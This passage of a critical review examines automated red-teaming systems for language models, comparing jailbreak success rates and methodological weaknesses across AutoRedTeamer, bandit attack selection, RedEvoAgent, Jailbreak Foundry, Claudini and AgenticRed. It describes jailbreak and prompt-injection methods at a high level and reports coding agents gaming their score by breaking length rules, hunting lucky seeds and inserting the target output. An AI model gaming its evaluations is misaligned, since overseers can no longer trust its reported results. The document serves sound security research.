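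RedCodeAgent also compares its agent with a fixed sequence of methods, which AutoRedTeamer does not do. Sending the unmodified request and then trying four jailbreak methods in turn succeeded on 68.64% of cases and took 150 seconds per case if it stopped at the first success. The agent succeeded on 72.47% in 121 seconds per case, although it also had a code-rewriting tool that the sequence lacked. Without memory, the agent succeeded on 61.23%, well below the fixed sequence. As with AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o, a language model choosing attacks without memory did no better than a simple fixed procedure.

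### Replacing the language model's judgment with a learned rule

If the record matters this much, a statistical rule might use it better than a language model does. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, from Capital One, describes a system that uses a bandit, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Each option combines a harmful request with a jailbreak tactic, drawn from about 50,000 requests and 13,000 tactics. An attacking model then writes the prompt from the chosen combination.

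In each trial, the bandit considers 500 random combinations. A small neural network, with about 2,200 weights in the basic version, estimates each one's expected success *μ_k* and the uncertainty *σ_k* of that estimate. The bandit then draws a random score for each combination and picks the highest:

$$\hat{r}_k \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2), \qquad k^* = \arg\max_k \hat{r}_k$$

A combination unlike any tried so far has a large *σ_k*, so it sometimes draws a high score and is tried. As evidence reduces the uncertainty, the bandit relies more on what has worked. AutoRedTeamer's ten-attempt rule is a cruder way to balance trying new combinations against reusing successful ones.

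The Capital One team ran 10,000 trials per target and compared two settings of the bandit against random combination. The ASR here is the share of trials that succeeded.

| Target | Random | Cautious bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.252 | 0.363 | 0.567 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.088 | 0.155 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.183 | 0.247 | 0.558 |

The gains are large, but the bandit chooses the harmful request as well as the tactic, so it can raise its score by repeating requests that the target answers more often. On Llama-3-70B, random combination had 876 successes from 864 distinct requests, while the aggressive bandit had 4,500 from 1,052. Successes rose fivefold, but the number of distinct requests rose by only 22%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing requests, whereas AutoRedTeamer's Strategy Designer is given a request and has to find an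 attack for it.

In the HarmBench test, the bandit chose only the tactic and scored 0.934 on Llama-3-70B. The test had no random baseline, and choosing tactics at random might also have scored well with up to 150 tries per request.

The bandit's learning carried over between targets. After training on Mistral-7B, the aggressive version scored 0.254 on Llama-3-70B with no further learning, nearly three times the rate for random selection but well short of the 0.450 it reached when trained on Llama itself. When trained on Llama and tested on Mistral, it scored almost as well as when trained on Mistral itself.

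None of these experiments compares the bandit with a language model that selects attacks. The bandit learned from 10,000 trials, while AutoRedTeamer makes two or three attempts at each of 240 requests. With so little data, a language model's general knowledge of which attacks suit which requests could easily be more useful than a well-designed statistical rule.

### When past experience misleads

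Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RedEvoAgent*, object to retrieving past attacks by similarity because a similar case isn't necessarily helpful, and the record of a successful attack doesn't show which step made it succeed. Misplaced credit can also reinforce itself. An agent that favours a certain tool will use it in many successful attacks, and a memory that credits every tool involved will then recommend that tool more strongly.

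RedEvoAgent instead condenses experience into one short document of advice for the attacking model. It first measures each attack tool separately on training cases. When an attack succeeds, RedEvoAgent credits only the last tool used. It accepts a revision of the document only if the score improves on separate validation cases, a check that AutoRedTeamer's memory lacks. However, the credit rule would not suit AutoRedTeamer's stacked rewrites, because it would give all the credit for the best pair to whichever attack came second.

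Zhang and colleagues tested agents that can use tools and change files. The results below are for two models running in Anthropic's Claude Code software. Agent Security Bench scores are success rates, and AgentHarm scores are average grades for how much of a harmful task the target completed. "Unguided" is RedEvoAgent's attacking model without the document.

| Benchmark and target | Plain request | Best single tool | Unguided | RedCodeAgent | RedEvoAgent |
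|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 91.8 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 93.2 |
| Agent Security Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.9 | 94.3 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 99.3 |
| AgentHarm, MiniMax-M2.5 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 15.4 | 20.9 | 20.8 |
| AgentHarm, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.7 | 67.9 | 34.3 | 37.5 | 74.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the last row that retrieved memory had no positive effect, because RedCodeAgent scored 37.5 and a single text-flipping tool scored 67.9. That comparison shows that RedCodeAgent chose its tools badly, but not that memory was the cause. The unguided attacker, a closer comparison, scored 34.3. RedCodeAgent scored higher than the unguided attacker in two of the four rows and lower in the other two. The two systems differ in more than memory, so this is weak evidence of harm, but the consistent benefit that Guo and colleagues reported doesn't appear here.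 Both agents also scored lower than the plain request in the last row, so a poorly chosen attack can be less effective than no attack.

The separate measurements of each tool were the kind of experience that mattered most in RedEvoAgent's ablations, which used the first row's benchmark and target. Without them, its score fell from 93.2% to 76.9%, about the same as with no document. Removing the attack histories lowered it to 85.0%, and removing the credit rule lowered it to 87.5%. AutoRedTeamer keeps a similar record of each attack's success rate, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that record separately from the remembered combinations.

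The best single tool scored 91.8% in the same setting, so the full system added only 1.4 points, less than one standard error. As with the fixed pair on Llama, most of the benefit came from finding one strong attack. But the gap was larger with MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, where RedEvoAgent scored 92.8% and the best single tool 81.1%.

Validation didn't always prevent bad lessons either. On AgentHarm with MiniMax-M2.5, a late revision raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1 but lowered the test score from 28.8 to 20.8. The revision replaced a policy of trying many different tools with one of repeating two of them, which happened to suit the 20 validation cases.

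## Can an agent turn research papers into working attacks?

AutoRedTeamer can only choose among the attacks in its library, so its results depend heavily on what the strategy proposer agent adds. Zhou and colleagues tested this by running the framework against Llama-3.1-70B with three libraries. The attack success rate was 0.82 with every attack, 0.78 with only the attacks the agent had coded, and 0.75 with only the four human attacks.

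Adding the agent's attacks to the human ones therefore raised the ASR by 7 points. If the runs are treated as independent samples of 240 requests, this gain is about 1.9 standard errors, and two equally good libraries would differ by at least that much about one time in sixteen. The paper's text gives 0.86 for the full library instead of 0.82, which would make the gain 11 points, or about three standard errors. The 0.82 figure is probably right, because it also appears in the main comparison and in the test of defences.

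It is clearer that the agent's attacks did about as well on their own as the human ones. But the agent did not come up with most of the ideas behind them. Zhou and colleagues write that it added eight attacks, but their appendix lists thirteen. Only two, based on obscure cultural references and logic puzzles, are labeled "novel". Two more come from specific papers, and the other nine are rewriting styles such as technical slang or an appeal to authority, some borrowed from Rainbow Teaming. A person could write instructions for those nine in an hour or so, so a library extended by hand would have been a useful comparison.

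Zhou and colleagues also list how well six attacks do alone against Llama-3.1-70B:

| Attack | Origin | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's jailbreak | Human | 0.63 |
| PAIR | Human | 0.60 |
| Cultural references | Agent's own proposal | 0.48 |
| Few-shot examples | Coded by the agent from a paper | 0.42 |
| Text-picture encoding | Human | 0.40 |
| Past-tense rewrite | Coded by the agent from a paper | 0.31 |

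Humans wrote the two best attacks in this list. According to the paper, the cultural-reference attack outperforms several human-written ones, but in this list it beats only the text-picture encoding. The other ten agent-coded attacks have no individual scores.

Weak attacks can still form a strong library together. If the three agent-coded attacks in the table succeeded independently and each were tried once, at least one would work on 79% of requests, which is close to what the whole agent-coded library scored.

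The past-tense rewrite barely exceeds the 30% success rate an attack needs to enter the library. How much the rewrite contributes is hard to tell, because Zhou and colleagues don't report how often Llama complies with unmodified requests. If the target already complied with a third of plain requests, a fixed threshold would admit an attack that does nothing. Comparing each attack with the plain request would fix this with little extra work.

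### The attack with published code

Zhou and colleagues print the code of only one attack, which is based on cultural references. The code has several faults, though it looks carefully written at first glance.

The program returns a usage record with each test case, but it sets the counts of model calls and tokens to zero and never updates them. Its first run makes at least four calls, three to check candidate settings and one or more to draft text. If attack memory relies on these records, the attack would appear to need no queries. The Strategy Designer is instructed to favour such attacks, so it would choose this one too often, and the published query counts would be too low. The framework might count calls elsewhere, such as in the shared software that sends them, but the paper doesn't explain how it counts them.

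The program also calls four helper functions that the listing does not define. Three write the instructions for the layered text central to the method, and the fourth checks the result. The program could inherit them from its base class, but this seems unlikely because they are so specific to this attack. Zhou and colleagues may also have shortened the listing. If the full program lacks the functions too, Python raises an error, the error handler catches it, and the program switches to a simpler version that drafts one short text. It still returns a test case and records the problem only in a line of the log.

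A badly written check can trigger the same fallback. The check prompts a model to point out anachronisms, then rejects any reply containing the word "anachronism", including a reply that there are none.

Even with all its helper functions, the program would do less than the proposal describes. It saves the first text that passes the checks and reuses it for every later request with the same sampling settings. Those requests would need no new text generation, but the cultural references would stop varying.

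The score of 0.48 therefore measures what the code does, which may not be what the agent proposed. The admission test doesn't check the code against the proposal or the source paper, so a program that always falls back to a simpler method can pass. This hardly matters to a company that just wants to find failures in its model, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know whether a published attack still works, because a low score could simply mean that the agent coded it badly.

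It's also unclear which method the agent implemented for the few-shot attack. The main text attributes the attack to one paper and the appendix to another. The method cited in the appendix selects examples using the target's internal probabilities, which aren't available in a black-box setting, so the agent must have coded something else.

One listing is not enough to show how common such faults are. AutoRedTeamer appears to have no public code repository, so it is hard for outsiders to inspect the other attacks.

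### Is the integration lifelong?

In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues ran a single round of attack integration, before the evaluation, though the paper's title refers to "lifelong attack integration" and they call the framework "continuously evolving" in the NeurIPS abstract. They did not test whether the agent keeps finding useful attacks over months, or whether an updated library does better than an old one against new models.

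A growing library could also cause problems. With fifty attacks, the ten-attempt rule would require 500 attempts before the Strategy Designer could concentrate on the most successful ones, and a run on 240 requests allows only about 500 to 700. Memory carried over from earlier runs would help, but success rates measured on an old target may not apply to a new one. The agent would probably have to remove attacks eventually, and the paper describes no procedure for that.

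Another weakness of the admission test is that its HarmBench requests may overlap with the 240 in the evaluation, though the benchmark has 160 other text requests that could have been used instead. Any inflation from admission alone is probably small, because the test makes only one yes-or-no decision per attack, but repeated revision could tailor an attack to the test's requests. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), removing one component of the system lowered its success rate by less than 2 points on the cases used to develop attacks but by nearly 18 on held-out cases, which is a reason to keep the two sets separate.

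### Rebuilding thirty published attacks

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, February 2026) is a better test of whether agents can code attacks from papers. It used agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and compared each one's attack success rate (ASR) with the figure in the original paper.

Their system divides the job among three agents. A planner turns the paper into a detailed specification and copies any prompt templates word for word. A coder implements the specification, and an auditor checks the code against it line by line and sends back corrections. The system then runs the attack under the original paper's conditions, with the same target, dataset and judge where possible, and compares the results. AutoRedTeamer has no equivalent of the auditor or this final comparison.

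On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points above the published figures and took 28 minutes each to build. The average gap is small partly because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. The gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, and six of the 30 exceeded 10 points in either direction. Fang and colleagues give the mean absolute gap as 5.7 points, though the ASRs in their table give 5.9. Some of this variation must be due to chance. Many of the rebuilt attacks' scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests each was tested on 50 requests, and with that many requests the standard error of an 80% success rate is nearly 6 points.

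The procedure also favours high scores. If an attack scores more than 10 points below its published figure, a more capable agent tries once to repair it, but an attack that scores more than 10 points above is left alone. The six attacks that went through this step had averaged 16.2 points below their published figures. Without it, all 30 attacks would have averaged nearly 2 points below. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest overshoot partly to more persistent retries, so this attack is better described as an improvement than as a faithful copy.

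Matching the ASR is also only indirect evidence of fidelity, since two different programs can have the same success rate. Besides comparing ASRs, Fang and colleagues checked how the attacks ran and manually audited some of them. Overall, this is good evidence that agents can now code most attacks of this kind, although people still chose the papers. AutoRedTeamer's agent chooses its own papers, but neither project tested that step.

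The original researchers' code helps a lot. Fang and colleagues tested the system on five attacks with and without it. The average ASR was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Without the code, one elaborate attack lost almost 49 points and a simple template lost 5. These five attacks aren't representative, because Fang and colleagues picked some of them for having ASRs far above the published figures. Among all 30 attacks, the eight with no usable official code averaged about 4.5 points below the published figures, and the other 22 averaged 2 points above.

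If AutoRedTeamer's agent works only from the abstracts and metadata that its search retrieves, it has far less information than even the paper-only version of Jailbreak Foundry, which could explain why it mostly produced attacks that simply rewrite the request. The past-tense attack is a possible example. Jailbreak Foundry classifies the original as an attack that samples several rewrites and keeps the best, and its version scored 84% on GPT-4o, against a published 88%. AutoRedTeamer describes only the rewriting, and its version scored 31% on Llama-3.1-70B. The targets and requests differ, so the lack of repeated sampling may account for only part of the gap.

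Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same judge throughout. The average ASR was 74.5% on GPT-4o but 29.5% on the newer GPT-5.1, where individual attacks scored from 0% to 94%. TAP, which had scored 86% on GPT-4o in the rebuilding test, never succeeded on GPT-5.1. These results support updating the attack library, and they show why a new attack needs testing on several targets before being discarded.

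### Writing new attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 published attacks with their results and had them try to improve on those attacks. The agent wrote a new algorithm, ran it within a fixed compute budget, studied the result and tried again, about 100 times per run. The algorithms search for a string of tokens that makes the target model produce a chosen output. AutoRedTeamer can't use them because they need gradients from inside the target.

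One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 47.5% for the best published one. A second, independent run reached 75%. Panfilov and colleagues report the version with the highest held-out score from each run. This inflates the results a little, but not enough to explain the whole improvement.

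The second result is more surprising, because the agent's algorithms also worked on a much larger model. The agent developed them on three small models, using random strings of tokens as the desired output. Panfilov and colleagues then used them for prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model is processing, against a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist such attacks. The best algorithm succeeded on all 50 held-out tasks. The best published method succeeded on 82%, even after automated tuning.

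The agent's success depended on the literature. In one test, Panfilov and colleagues gave the agent a single older attack and internet access instead of the full library. Its best loss, a measure of how far the target was from producing the desired output, was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the library. The agent made most of its progress by combining published methods and adjusting their settings, and few of its ideas were new. AutoRedTeamer is built on the same premise, that an agent does better when it starts from other people's attacks.

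The agents also cheated. Late in one run, Claude started using strings longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. This greatly improved its score on the development request but didn't help on held-out requests. An agent based on GPT-5.5 found that it could put the desired output into the input. AutoRedTeamer's strategy proposer agent also uses a test score to revise its code, and its admission test has no held-out set to expose tricks like these.

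### Evolving the whole workflow

AutoRedTeamer can add attacks, but its sequence of five modules is fixed. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) argues that such hand-designed workflows reflect their designers' biases, and lets a language model redesign the entire system. GPT-5 writes several complete red-teaming programs per generation. The program that performs best on a small test set gets a full evaluation and joins an archive, which GPT-5 uses to design the next generation.

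The evolved systems reached attack success rates of 96% on Llama-2-7B, 98% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B, using HarmBench's requests and judge. Yuan and colleagues then ran them on commercial models without adapting them further. The table compares the results with those of X-Teaming, the strongest competing method on these targets.

| Target | AgenticRed | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 95.5% |
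| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 99.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 47.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 67.9% |

The evolved systems clearly work on models much newer than AutoRedTeamer's targets. The evidence that they beat the best hand-designed system, X-Teaming, is weaker. Yuan and colleagues took the X-Teaming figures from another paper, and the evolved systems have a large lead only on GPT-5.2. For Haiku, their text gives 44% instead of 48%, and the lower figure would put X-Teaming ahead. They didn't include AutoRedTeamer in the comparison.

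Because the programs can query the judge during an attack and stop once it reports a success, they could learn to exploit its mistakes. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by asking five people to assess 200 responses. The judge agreed with the majority 88.5% of the time, but it flagged a quarter of the responses that people considered harmless. A second judge, which grades the quality of harmful answers from 0 to 1, gave an average of 0.58 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.12 for AutoDAN-Turbo. The attacks are therefore mostly real, although an ASR of 96% probably overstates how useful they are to an attacker.

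The starting material mattered here too. The archive began with two hand-designed systems, and when Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger one, the search stopped improving after the second generation. Results were also much worse when the designer was DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5.

GPT-5 relied on the archive and its knowledge of jailbreaks from training, and it kept reusing the same techniques. Over ten generations against Llama-2-7B, attack templates appeared ten times and a method for suppressing refusals eight times. A literature search like AutoRedTeamer's might add variety by supplying attacks published after the model's training data ends, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.
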